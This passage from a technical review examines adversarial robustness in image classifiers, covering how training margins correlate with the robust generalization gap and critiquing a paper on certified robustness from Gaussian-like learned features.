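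One of their measures is the probability margin, which is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class. They averaged it over the training images, both before and after an attack. They compared it with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put all networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the quantities are unrelated.

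The table also gives the average correlation within groups of networks that had nearly the same loss on attacked training images.

| Measure on the training set | Correlation with the gap, all networks | Within groups of similar training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Probability margin, unperturbed images | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Inverse of a low-percentile margin, attacked images | 0.35 | 0.05 |
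| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input, unperturbed images | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The correlation of 0.79 means that in about nine out of ten pairs of networks, the one with the larger average margin had the larger gap. If a large training margin guaranteed good generalization, the correlation would be negative. In the Gaussian model, too, the training margin is largest when the classifier relies most on memorized noise.

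However, part of this correlation is built into the comparison. A network that fits attacked training images well has both a large margin and a low robust training error on them, and the low error directly increases the gap. The correlation almost vanished when Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, so the margin had mostly measured how closely a network fitted its training set.

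The low-percentile measure inverts the margin, so its positive correlation with the gap links smaller margins to larger gaps, as margin theory would suggest. But the correlation is weak and nearly disappears within the groups. Input sensitivity had the most consistent correlation with the gap. More sensitive networks tended to have smaller gaps, although one might expect low sensitivity to indicate robustness.

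These results do not directly test the theorems for support vector machines, because the probability margin is a difference between outputs, not a Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary. Margin bounds for neural networks also usually depend on the size of the weights. The experiment does show that a larger margin on attacked training images does not reliably indicate robustness on new ones. Kim and colleagues found similar correlations for margin measures among more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

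A similar problem arises without an adversary. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures are fragile, meaning they shift greatly after modest changes in training that hardly affect a network's performance on new data.

Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, argue that existing bounds for robust error are often loose and describe a network at only one moment, so they can miss how robust overfitting develops during training. In their account, when the step size for updating the weights drops, random fluctuations in the weights shrink and robust accuracy jumps. As training continues, the loss becomes more sharply curved as a function of the weights, and robust accuracy on test images gradually falls.

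### How Gaussian are learned features?

The features that a trained network computes from a photograph might come closer to the Gaussian model than the pixels, which do not follow it. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) build a classifier on this idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. An encoder turns each image into a list of 128 features, and the classifier fits a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix to each class.

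Additional training produces the Gaussian structure, although the paper's title suggests that a pretrained network already has it. The paper starts from FARE-4, an image encoder already trained to resist attacks, and keeps its weights fixed. It then trains additional layers on top, with losses that separate the classes and push the variance within each class to be equal in all directions. For ImageNet, another loss directly penalizes departures from a Gaussian.

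They report that after this training every class passes Mardia's test, which checks a distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails. Passing means only that the test found no significant departure from a Gaussian. They also give an average "score", 0.027 for CIFAR-10, but do not define it, so it is hard to interpret. If it were a p-value, it would fail the test at the usual 5% level.

The main theorem allows for features that are only approximately Gaussian. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier provably labels correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true feature distribution and the fitted one is at most D, the certified accuracy is at most √(D/2) lower than it would be for the fitted distribution.

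This allowance can be large even for perfectly Gaussian features. A mean and a covariance matrix in 128 dimensions have 8,384 free parameters. If the classes hardly overlap, fitting these parameters to the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class gives a divergence of about 8,384/(2 · 5,000) = 0.84 from estimation error alone. The theorem then allows certified accuracy to drop by up to 65 percentage points.

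The classifier's reported results are much better than this guarantee. On CIFAR-10 it has 90.14% standard accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy against l2 perturbations of size 0.5. But the certificate requires a limit on how much the encoder can magnify a small change to the image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this limit instead of proving it, so the certified accuracy is only as reliable as their estimate.

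They also state how many examples are needed to estimate the certified radius in a Gaussian mixture. In the printed theorem, this number grows as d^(1/4). However, their proof bounds the estimation error by order (d/n)^(1/4), so the number of examples sufficient for a fixed error grows in proportion to d.

Even if learned features were exactly Gaussian, the √d factor in the number of examples needed for robustness would not necessarily apply to them. The adversary changes pixels, and the encoder turns those changes into feature changes of a different shape and size. There are also far fewer features than pixels. With 128 features and ε = 1/4, the factor ε²√d is only 0.7, so under the Gaussian model robust learning would need hardly any additional examples. Much of the data needed for robustness may already have been used to train the encoder, and counting only the images used to fit the final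 classifier would leave it out.
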